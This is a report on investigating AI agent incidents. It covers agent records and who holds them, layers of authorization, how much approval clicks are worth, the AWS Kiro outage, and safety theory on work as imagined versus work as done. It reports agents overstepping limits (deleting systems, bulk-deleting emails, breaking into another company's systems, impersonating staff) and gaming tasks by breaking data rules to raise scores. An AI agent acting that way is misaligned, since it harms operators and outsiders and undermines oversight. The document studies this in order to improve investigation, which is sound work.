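# Investigating AI agent incidents when authorized and actual behavior have drifted apart

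## AI agents, the records they leave and the question an investigator asks

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work on a task, with little or no human direction at each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and analyse data. When an agent causes harm, an investigator has to establish what it did and compare that with what the people in charge of it had approved. Agents are in one respect easier to investigate than people, because almost everything they do passes through other software that can log it. But different companies hold the logs, some logs last only a few weeks, and no single log is enough to make the comparison.

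### From instruction to effect

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text in small pieces called tokens. A model alone cannot open a file or send money. The software around it, called the scaffold (or harness), assembles the model's input, reads its output and carries out the actions requested in the output. Each request to run a command, query a database or send a message is a tool call. Many tools require credentials, such as a password or a logged-in account, which help determine what the agent can access. Most agents also have some form of memory, such as notes from earlier sessions or documents that the scaffold retrieves and adds to the input.

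*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer at OpenAI, follows one small task through Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the programmer's own computer. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers. Along with this request, the scaffold sends the model general instructions, a list of the available tools, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder, and a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands may run) with rules on when to ask the user for permission. The model returns some reasoning and a tool call, in this case a command to print the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the result to everything that came before, and sends it all back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model returns a message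 to the user instead of another tool call.

Bolin notes that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it has written or edited, although every turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". By the time the agent sends that message, the file on the disk has already changed. The message is only the agent's account of the work, which an investigator can check against the file.

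The sandbox in this example covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The user sees one agent, but it may therefore be working under several sets of restrictions at once.

### Which records arise, and who holds them

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support agent that can look up accounts, check whether a customer is eligible for a refund, issue credits and pass a case to a human. A single refund could leave five kinds of record.

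| Record | What it contains | In the refund case | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The stored sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run | The customer's message, the refund policy, the call to the refund tool and its result | The company running the agent; for a time, also the model's developer |
| Reasoning trace (chain of thought) | The text the model writes while working out what to do | Sentences weighing whether the customer is eligible | The model's developer; customers may get only a summary |
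| Scaffold log | The workings of the surrounding software: filters, retries, errors, timings | A time-out in the eligibility check | The company running the scaffold |
| Log of the system acted upon | The requests that reached that system and the changes they made | Amount, account, time and credential | Whoever runs the payment system |
| Approval records | Decisions about what the agent may do | The refund limit and the manager's sign-off | The company using the agent, often across several departments |

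The reasoning trace is the hardest record for outsiders to get. In Codex, the user's machine receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a long conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, part of which is also encrypted. An investigator with a complete list of the agent's actions may therefore still not know what information the model had when it took the last one.

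If harm comes to light in the third month after an agent acted, the developer's copy of the transcript may also be gone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored by default.

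Sometimes an investigator can get records only from the party the agent acted on. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's site and impersonated staff during another company's evaluation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, likewise had to reconstruct from its own side some 17,600 actions by OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. A website's log contains the requests that arrived but not normally the instruction that led to them, and it may not even identify the agent. One entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public list of agent activity on the internet, describes a series of newspaper searches with the remark "Model and operator unknown."

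Approval records are the most scattered. Some are technical, like the permission settings in Codex. If a user changes those settings during a session, the scaffold adds a new message and keeps the earlier one, so the transcript preserves the change. Other approvals are recorded in policies, tickets, contracts and emails, or were given in conversations that nobody wrote down. A setting that lets an agent issue refunds is not by itself evidence that anyone with the authority to allow this agreed to it.

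### Incidents and near misses

The usual definition of an incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, an AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a "series of events" in which one or more AI systems cause harm, directly or indirectly, because of how people developed or used them or because they malfunctioned. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

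- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property, so a run of wrongly paid refunds would qualify as an AI incident. Ezell and colleagues cite another case that would qualify, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have led to an incident. The definition includes the words "series of events" partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one, so an incident need not happen at a single moment.

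This definition depends on whether harm occurred, regardless of whether the operator approved what the agent did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, uses "incident" differently. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, whether or not harm followed. Many of them, such as cheating on a test task, would at most be hazards under the OECD's definitions.

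The way METR chose its 44 cases limits what can be concluded from their number. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search: 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports developers publish on new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's large share reflects how much it publishes more than how its models compare with others. The list includes only cases with enough detail to describe, and there is no total number of runs from which to calculate how often such cases occur.

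The agent did not take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs in any of the 44 cases on METR's list. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on those records, but a case in which an agent had erased them would have been much less likely to make the list.

Later reporting suggests a far larger number. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from September, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic agent behaviour. The figure includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies tried to make the models misbehave, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. Even if many of these episodes are left out, agent incidents in METR's broad sense are now common enough that companies need a routine way of investigating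 them.

### Why the same instruction can produce different runs

An investigator can often work out what an ordinary program did from its code and input. This fails for an agent because the scaffold's code only determines which tool calls are possible, and which of them occur depends on the model's output.

Hydari and Iqbal divide an agent's work into rounds. Round $r$ starts from a state, $S_r$, which includes the goal, the conversation so far, memory, tools and surroundings. From this state the model produces a text, $Y_r$. The scaffold extracts an action, $A_r$, from the text and carries it out, and the result, $O_r$, becomes part of the next round's starting state. Chance enters mainly at $Y_r$, because the model gives every possible next token a probability and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different token can lead to a different tool call,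 whose result feeds into every later round.

In principle, repeating the draw with the same model, input, settings, numerical environment and random-number generator state gives the same $Y_r$. A deployed agent rarely meets those conditions. Databases change between runs, tools time out, and a hosted model processes requests in batches, whose composition can slightly shift the probabilities. Even setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, does not remove the variation. *ReFold* (2026) tested seven configurations of a coding agent twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature zero. Every configuration solved some tasks only on the first attempt and others only on the second.

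In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times with the same data, prompt, budget and type of machine. Of the 312 runs, 302 followed the task's rules on data use. The other ten broke them, either by training on a labelled file meant for evaluation or by computing statistics from the batch of flights they were scoring. Those ten had the same prompt and settings as the compliant runs of the same combination. They also had the seven highest scores, so an operator who kept the best-scoring program would have kept one that broke the rules.

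Some tasks are more predictable than this. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), one agent attempted 50 short computer tasks five times each, and 48 of them received identical scores on all five attempts. Those tasks took about six batches of actions each. Scores can vary much more on longer work across several applications. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper's explanation is that small early differences, such as which application the agent opens first or whether it retries a failed step, compound as the run goes on. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the 60,000 runs behind *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) diverged within the first few percent of tokens.

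As a run gets longer and more complicated, an investigator can infer less from the instruction and the code, and has to rely more on the record of that run. Running the agent again is still useful as evidence of what it tends to do, but the investigator needs the records to establish what it did in the original run.

### What the investigator has to find out

An investigator has to use those records to determine what someone with the authority to decide had approved the agent to do, what the agent did, and how the gap between the two arose and why it lasted.

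Suppose an operator authorized a support agent to issue refunds only after an eligibility check. The payment log lists 900 refunds, and the transcripts show that the agent issued 200 of them without a check first. These records don't show why. The checking tool may have kept timing out, someone may have reworded the prompt, the model may have been replaced with a new version, or a manager may have told a colleague in passing that the check was optional for small sums. The records also don't explain why the practice went on for four months although the payment team had the figures all along. An engineer can repair a tool that times out, but if several people knew about the missing checks and let them continue, that repair will not prevent the next case.

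The Decoder summarises METR's own list of questions for serious cases. The questions cover which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They examine what the agent did and why in depth, but they largely presuppose that the behaviour was out of bounds. That is reasonable when agents have broken into another company's systems. With the refunds, that is in dispute, so the investigator has to establish what was approved before calling anything a deviation.

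Ezell and colleagues draw their method from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, procedures and organisations. Aviation investigators, for instance, use a scheme that sorts causes into four levels, from the organisation and its supervisors down to the unsafe act. Ezell and colleagues trace a similar chain for agents, from training and scaffold, through the task and its tools, to errors in observing, understanding, deciding and acting. They add that these errors are observable flaws in behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

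This research is useful because its investigators have long worked with the same kind of evidence. A nurse or a pilot follows written procedures that don't settle every action, two competent people may handle the same situation differently, and the reasons for an accident often lie partly with an organisation far from the scene. The fit is imperfect because a transcript can preserve an agent's actions in far more detail than anyone has for a nurse's shift, and an investigator can run an agent again from a saved point. Thousands of copies of one model may also be working at once, so a habit that would spread slowly through a hospital ward can appear in every copy on the day of an update.

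## What counts as authorized

An agent's action is authorized if a person or body entitled to decide has approved it, for a purpose and within limits. An investigator therefore has to find that approval and determine what it covered.

In an invented example, an online shop's AI agent may refund up to $200 for damaged goods after checking a photo of the damage. A human must approve anything above that. A customer claims $300 for a broken lamp. The agent checks the photo and pays two refunds of $150. The payment system accepts both because each is below $200, and no human looks at the claim.

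### Permission, instruction and preference

Permission is what the technical system lets the agent do. The shop's payment system lets the agent make any number of refunds of up to $200 each. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also separates authorization from authentication, which establishes who is making a request. A valid credential can prove that a request came from the refund agent without proving that anyone approved the refund. Credentials are usually too coarse to prove approval. For example, a credential that lets an agent send email does not normally specify the recipients or the task the user had in mind.

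People can give an agent instructions that exceed their authority. A customer who writes "refund the full $300 now" has no power to approve the payment. A limit can also remain in force after the agent has lost the instruction that expressed it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her go-ahead. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. The lost instruction helps explain the deletions, but the researcher had still not authorized them.

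What the user would have wanted is another separate matter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond them. Yan separately recorded whether participants wanted the assistant to take each kind of action alone, ask first or never take it. Someone may want a ride to the airport and still want the assistant to ask before spending money on it.

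Participants also often welcomed actions they had not requested. Among those who had to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed a public post about the trip. If the assistant had made the call without asking, most would probably not have minded, but none would have approved it. An investigator can consider likely consent when judging how serious a deviation was, but likely consent does not make the action authorized.

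### Where approval comes from

Approval for a single refund can come from several places, each of which leaves something open.

| Layer | In the refund case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Law and contract | Consumer law may oblige the shop to refund a faulty lamp in full | Who inside the shop may decide to pay |
| Organizational policy | The $200 limit, the photo check and human approval above the limit | Whether the limit applies to a payment, an item or a claim |
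| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | A sentence restating the limit | Whether its writer reproduced the policy correctly |
| Task instruction | "Handle today's damage claims" | Nearly all the details |
| Technical permission | The payment system rejects single refunds above $200 | Whether anyone with authority chose that setting |
| Approval at the moment of action | A team leader clicks to allow one refund | What the team leader saw, and how much they may approve |
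| Authority passed between agents | A support agent asks a payment agent to refund $150 | Whether the request included the claim total and the limit |
| Tolerated practice | A supervisor has seen split refunds and let them pass | Whether the supervisor had the power to change the limit |

When these layers conflict, the investigator should ask who had the power to change the limit. A team leader who may approve refunds of up to $500 can make an exception for a $300 claim. An engineer who types $2,000 into the system prompt by mistake has not raised the limit, even if the payment system accepts the larger sum. A specific decision by someone entitled to make exceptions overrides a general rule. Without such a decision, the action must stay within every limit that applies.

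Law needs separate treatment because it also governs the shop's dealings with outsiders. Company policy cannot authorize an illegal act. A court may also hold a business to something nobody inside it approved, if the business led the other party to believe that its representative had the power to act. Under this common-law doctrine, called apparent authority, the customer may be entitled to keep the $300 even though the split refund broke the shop's own rules.

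Surapani and colleagues hold that authority should narrow as it passes from one agent to another, so that a sub-agent never receives more than its part of the task needs. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment, which the agent treats as an instruction and passes to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the original task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request. Each piece of software recognizes the one before it, yet the user has approved only a summary. To detect this, an investigator has to trace the authority back to a person, which requires a log of each handover.

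Tolerated practice is the hardest layer to assess. If the manager who set the $200 limit sees split refunds in a weekly report, understands them and lets them continue, the manager has in effect changed the rule, and the shop can hardly claim that the agent acted against its wishes. If the only person who noticed was a supervisor with no say over the limit, the practice is still unauthorized, and the supervisor's silence is part of what went wrong. Supervisors may also become more lenient over time, so the investigator needs to find out what each of them knew at the time of the refund in question.

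Often no layer covers the action. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh point out that users delegate discretion as well as action when they give an agent a goal and let it choose the procedure. A step is therefore not a deviation just because no rule lists it. The refund agent needs no explicit approval to email the customer a receipt, which is an ordinary part of paying a refund. Closing the customer's account to clear the claim from the queue would be a deviation, because nobody approved the agent for that purpose and the customer would bear the consequences.

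Huang proposes a stricter test, drawn from a Google DeepMind framework. If nobody can formally specify the expected outcome of an instruction, the instruction grants a license rather than defining a task. Huang accepts that, by this standard, most open-ended use of agents is licensing. The test is a useful warning to operators but too blunt for an investigator, since even a vague instruction has a purpose and usually some limits. Where the evidence does not settle whether an action fell within those limits, the investigator should record the finding as "undetermined" and name whoever should have made the rule.

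### Permitted steps, unauthorized result

In the refund case, the payment system applies its limit to each payment. If $r_i$ is the amount of the $i$-th refund on a claim, the system checks that

$$r_i \le 200 \quad \text{for each } i.$$

The policy was meant to ensure that, unless a human approves,

$$\sum_i r_i \le 200.$$

Two payments of $150 satisfy the first condition but violate the second. Each tool call was within bounds on its own, so an investigator who examines the calls one by one will find nothing wrong.

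The shop set the $200 refund limit because it wanted a person to look at larger claims. A limit on single payments would never have that effect if the agent could divide any claim into small enough pieces. This counts against reading the policy as allowing two refunds for one claim, although the policy does not forbid them. Two refunds would be easier to defend if the customer had reported two broken lamps worth $150 each, because they might then be separate decisions, both within the limit. The investigator has to find out whether the people who set the limit were thinking of payments, items or claims, and then add up the refunds in that unit. The result is the same whether the agent split the payment to get around the limit or by accident, but the reason matters for preventing another case.

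Surapani and colleagues describe the same problem with information. An agent may have approval to read a confidential file and to send email, though nobody has approved emailing the file's contents. An assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, messages and contacts can also infer relationships that no single source discloses. The review lists limiting such combinations and enforcing limits at each tool call as the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Adding more approvals does not necessarily help, because a record might show what Huang calls "forty-seven green lights" without revealing where the steps were leading.

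### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service went down for 13 hours after engineers used Kiro, the company's own coding agent. The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated such tools as extensions of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, although AWS normally requires it.

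Amazon replied on its own news site, attributing the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company described a limited disruption in one region to one service, a tool that helps customers track their cloud spending. It said the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or with manual action. In further remarks quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

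Amazon's explanation is about permission. If the engineer's role was broader than expected, Kiro could do things that the people responsible for access had not meant to allow. That is evidence that the deletion was permitted but not authorized, and it does little to clear the agent. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro still chose the deletion over a less drastic repair. Their account also leaves open whether the deletion was authorized, because the engineer may have approved it when Kiro asked, or may have turned such requests off.

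Whether the deletion was authorized depends largely on whether a second person had to approve it. The Financial Times reported that AWS would normally have required a second person's approval, but Amazon lists mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems customers use) among the safeguards it added afterwards. Both can be true if the earlier requirement covered only some changes, or if it was a custom and not a rule. If the requirement did cover this change, the engineer could not have authorized the deletion alone, regardless of what they clicked. Otherwise, the engineer may have been entitled to approve it, in which case the deletion was authorized, though unwise.

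An investigator could probably decide between these possibilities by checking the access policy in force that day, the history of the engineer's role, Kiro's settings, and the text of the task and any approval. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly. The public evidence indicates that the permissions were broader than Amazon intended, but it doesn't show whether anyone with the authority to approve the deletion did so.

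### What a click on an approval prompt is worth

Kiro's default requests for authorization would matter more if people usually read such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier figure of 93% in *Let the Agent Do It?*. A high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

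Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Even so, the fall within sessions suggests that repeated prompts made people less attentive.

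Surveys of practitioners also suggest that many approve agent actions without close review. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also read the approval prompts.

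How strongly a click shows that a person wanted an action depends on how much more often people approve actions they want than actions they don't. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action approved 94% of the actions the tasks required and 40% of those beyond them, so a click multiplied the odds that an action belonged to the task by $0.94/0.40 \approx 2.3$. For Claude Code, a rough comparison of the 97% approval rate in ordinary use with the testers' 86% approval of the dangerous command gives a ratio of about 1.1, which makes a click almost no evidence that the person wanted the action.

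There is still a good case for treating the click as binding. The person had the power to refuse, the software displayed the command, and the agent waited for an answer. If people could disown approvals by saying they had not read them, nobody could rely on an approval, and people would have little reason to read the next one. For similar reasons, businesses hold people to signatures on documents they have only skimmed. It would also be odd to blame an agent for failing to obtain consent when it asked and received a yes.

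One argument against treating every approval click as full consent is that a command may have effects its text does not reveal. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described approving an action, only for the agent to do something different. The operator also chooses how many prompts people receive and how much time they have to answer. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent. If every click counts as full consent, a company can shift responsibility to its staff just by adding prompts.

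These arguments are partly about two different questions, whether the click authorized the action and whether the person who clicked deserves the blame. A click authorizes the action displayed, as far as that person's authority extends and as far as the prompt disclosed what mattered. It does not show that the person thought about the action, and it does not approve a sequence of actions that the prompts never displayed. Suppose the refund agent had asked a team leader to approve each $150 payment, with prompts that showed only the amount and the customer's name. The team leader would have authorized two payments but not a $300 settlement. If the second prompt had also shown the claim total and the sum already paid, the same click would have approved the whole settlement.

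Approval of a plan is usually better evidence of what a user authorized than approval of an individual permission request. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans probably need changes more often, but a rejection rate that high also means that many people read them.

### Authorization at the time of the act

An investigator has to judge an action by the approvals in force when the agent took it. If Amazon introduced mandatory peer review only after the outage, that requirement cannot make the December deletion a breach of policy. If the shop raises its refund limit to $500 in June, a split refund from March is still unauthorized. If it lowers the limit to $100 instead, a $150 refund that was authorized in March remains authorized. After serious harm, investigators may be tempted to read the old rule more strictly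 than anyone did at the time.

Authority can also lapse during a single run. Surapani and colleagues note that a credential may remain valid after the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions, so a call that is valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth. If the customer withdraws the claim after the first $150, the agent has no authority to pay a second $150, even though nothing in the payment system has changed. An operator may also connect new tools to an agent that it approved for a narrower job. An agent approved to read a calendar may later be able to make payments without anyone having reconsidered the approval.

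An investigator who relies on current settings can misjudge which rules applied during an incident. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated check decides whether to allow most actions, instead of the user. Claude Code also ignores the user's broadest standing permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python command, but it leaves them in the settings file and applies them again when the user switches modes. An investigator who has only that file could conclude that a standing permission allowed a command when the automated check did. In that case, no human approved the particular command, and the closest thing to an approval is the decision to use auto mode or leave it on.

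Organizations also revise their documents after an event. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon papers on a later series of outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The deletion may have corrected an error, but an investigator who received only the final version could not check. The same problem arises when someone has edited a refund policy since the refund and the investigator has only the edited version.

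## Work as imagined, prescribed, disclosed and done

After finding out what someone approved, an investigator has to compare it with what happened. Researchers who study human work distinguish three descriptions of a job from the work itself, which they call work as done. Work as imagined is a manager's picture of the job, work as prescribed is the procedure in a manual, and work as disclosed is the account that whoever did the job gives afterwards. The same terms help to sort the evidence that an AI agent leaves.

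### Task and activity

The distinction between prescribed and real work comes from French-language ergonomics, the study of how to fit work to the people who do it. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces it to Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Faverge, a statistician, who worked at a centre that selected adults for training courses. They found that the centre's aptitude tests did not match the characteristics of real jobs. In a 1955 book on the analysis of work, Ombredane separated "the What and the How", meaning the requirements of a job and how the people observed really meet them. French-speaking ergonomists call the first the task, or prescribed work, and the second the activity, or real work.

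Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, helped spread a similar pair of terms in English. *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) uses "work as imagined" for people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how work should be done, and "work as done" for how someone actually does something, in one case or routinely. People also imagine their own work, but a nurse whose plan for the morning fails will notice by noon and change it, while someone who wrote the ward's procedure months earlier in another building doesn't get that feedback.

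Hollnagel's first term covers both a manager's belief and a written rule. Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist, separates them and adds a term for what people say about work. *HindSight*, an aviation safety magazine, and Patient Safety Learning's *Reflection on the varieties of human work* both present the resulting four varieties:

- Work as imagined is what people believe about work that others do.
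- Work as prescribed is the "correct" way to work, as set out in rules, procedures, checklists and job descriptions.
- Work as disclosed is what people say or write about the work.
- Work as done is what people actually do.

In *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, Shorrock (2020) also counts an account as disclosure when it comes from someone who did not do the work. An investigator should keep such accounts separate from those of people who did the work, because a press officer and an operator, for example, draw on different knowledge.

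A surgeon's account in HindSight's *More views from elsewhere* (2017) includes all four kinds of work. A supervisor at a distant site writes the safety policy for an operating theatre's new laser without knowing how the theatre works, and never updates the policy. The staff find parts of it impractical and work around them. When the supervisor visits, the staff say that everyone follows the rules exactly. If a patient is then hurt, the hospital judges the staff by the outdated policy.

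These staff know that their account is false, but people can also give a wrong account without hiding anything. Another contributor to HindSight describes how clinicians resuscitating a patient after cardiac arrest almost always force too much air into the lungs. They can explain why this is harmful, but they do not notice themselves doing it or remember it afterwards, so they would sincerely give an interviewer the wrong answer.

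Written records can also be a form of disclosure. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each dose. The researcher judged the second check "performative at best", and one nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. The two signatures therefore don't prove that both nurses checked the dose.

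### What observers found at the bedside

*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) measured the gap between rule and practice for infusions (drugs and fluids dripped into a vein) at 16 English National Health Service trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Between April 2015 and December 2016, pairs of trained observers, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, compared 2,008 running infusions with the prescription and the local policy. When they found a deviation, they asked staff about it if necessary and rated how likely it was to harm the patient. The researchers called the more serious deviations errors and the minor ones discrepancies.

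Observers found at least one error in 11.5% of infusions and at least one discrepancy in 53%. They judged 23 errors, affecting 1.1% of infusions, to be potentially harmful, and none likely to cause lasting harm. Most discrepancies were harmless partly because of the method, since the observers' judgement of harm decided what counted as a discrepancy. A more informative finding is that trusts with many discrepancies did not tend to have many errors, although 16 trusts are too few to rule out a connection.

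The companion paper, *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Lyons and colleagues, 2018), reports that the share of infusions with a procedural or documentation deviation ranged from 9.9% at one trust to 100% at another. Much of that range came from differences in the trusts' rules. Eight trusts had no general requirement to label the tubing, so unlabelled tubing there generally didn't count as a deviation. Another required the drug, strength, route, volume, patient, expiry time and preparer's name on every line, and 83.5% of its infusions did not meet that requirement. At a third trust, the observers learned of the labelling rule only near the end of the study, because it was in a policy about something else. Deviation counts can therefore mislead, because a strict rule that nobody knows about produces many deviations without changing what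 happens to patients.

Whether an infusion was authorized also depended on the hospital. Lyons and colleagues counted 76 infusions that nobody had properly ordered, and almost half of these were fluids to flush the line. Some hospital trusts let nurses give such flushes without an order, while others required one.

### Hollnagel's argument

Hollnagel concludes that a difference between work as imagined and work as done is not in itself a fault. The argument has three premises:

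1. A procedure assumes certain conditions, and its author cannot foresee exactly how real conditions will differ.
2. People therefore have to adjust what they do in order to get the work done.
3. The adjustments that lead to accidents are of the same kind as those that normally lead to success.

Hollnagel accepts that the first premise is weaker in highly regular work such as making computer chips or medicines, where companies pay to keep conditions within narrow limits. Conditions in hospitals vary more. In one case in the infusion study, a doctor had prescribed a litre of saline containing a dose of potassium, but the trust did not stock that mixture. Staff gave two half-litre bags instead, with the potassium in one of them. No one could have followed the prescription exactly, so the case supports the second premise as well. The adjustment also had a drawback, because the notes did not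 make clear which bag came first.

The study's best evidence for the third premise is that nurses sometimes corrected a prescription that looked wrong and gave the drug without getting the order changed. In several instances the prescription was indeed inaccurate. In another, a doctor had prescribed an antibiotic over three hours because the patient's kidneys were failing, but nurses gave it over the usual three to five minutes. The reason for the slow infusion was in notes they had not read. The nurses followed the same habit in all these cases, presumably with the same intention.

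If the premises hold, finding a deviation after an accident tells an investigator little until someone has checked how common it is when nothing goes wrong. Let $D$ be the deviation. Its value as evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{harm})}{P(D \mid \text{no harm})}.$$

About half of all infusions have some discrepancy. If an investigator finds one in the infusion of a patient who came to harm, it may have had nothing to do with the harm, unless discrepancies are much more common in harmful cases. Hollnagel complains that organisations rarely measure how common discrepancies are overall, because they examine work as done after a failure and almost never when things go well.

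A gap between procedure and practice can still be harmful, and the procedure may still be right. Hollnagel rejects both forcing practice to match the procedure and rewriting the procedure to match practice. He wants organisations to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation "within acceptable limits". Airlines already treat gaps as information. According to *Safety analysis over time*, airline investigators may follow up a discrepancy as small as the order in which mechanics replace bolts, and they examine the manual as closely as the mechanics' work.

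### Leveson's critique and the replies to it

Hollnagel expanded this argument into a programme called Safety-II, which studies why things go right, and contrasted it with "Safety-I", which only tries to stop things going wrong. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on safety for 40 years, considers Safety-II "a giant step backward". In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) first objects that Safety-I is a straw man. Engineers have tried for generations to prevent accidents in advance, and she has never met one who believed that designers could foresee everything.

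Some people do hold roughly the view Hollnagel attacks. His article quotes supporters of the "Zero Accident Vision", who describe it as based on a belief that all accidents are preventable. But they come from workplace safety, a field that Leveson accuses Hollnagel of confusing with the engineering of aircraft and reactors. The argument about gaps does not depend on this dispute, because none of its premises is about what engineers used to believe.

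*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) raises two further objections that do bear on it. The first is that "going right" has no fixed meaning, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota and poison the neighbourhood on the same day. The second is that past success is poor evidence of safety, because a practice may work for years under familiar conditions and fail when they change, while people grow more confident in the meantime. Hollnagel's third premise supports this second objection, because if the same adjustment can lead to success or disaster, a long run of successes does not show that it is safe. The theories of drift start from this problem.

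Leveson also argues that organisations can constrain variation without losing its benefits. Airlines require pilots to lock the cockpit door. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used that lock to keep the captain out and crashed the aircraft, but the rule prevents more harm than it causes. People can adapt only if the system lets them learn in time that something is going wrong and gives them some means of intervening. At Fukushima the operators were trained and willing, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment they needed.

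The blog post *Safe by design?* (2020) describes the remaining disagreement well. Leveson holds that if a system depends on people's adaptations to stay safe, its engineers have not finished their job. Researchers in resilience engineering, Hollnagel's tradition, answer that complex systems are too messy for that job ever to be finished, so the dependence is inevitable. Leveson is probably right about known hazards, which designers can often remove, but the resilience engineers are probably right about hazards nobody has thought of.

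For an investigator, the two positions are closer than their tone suggests. Leveson agrees that people usually vary their performance for very good reasons and that operators should not blindly follow an unsafe procedure. Neither Leveson nor Hollnagel would treat a departure from the procedure as an explanation of an accident. Hollnagel leaves open where the "acceptable limits" lie, and Leveson adds a test for this. A variation matters for safety when it takes the system outside safe boundaries, and the investigator then has to explain why the design allowed that.

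### The four varieties applied to agents

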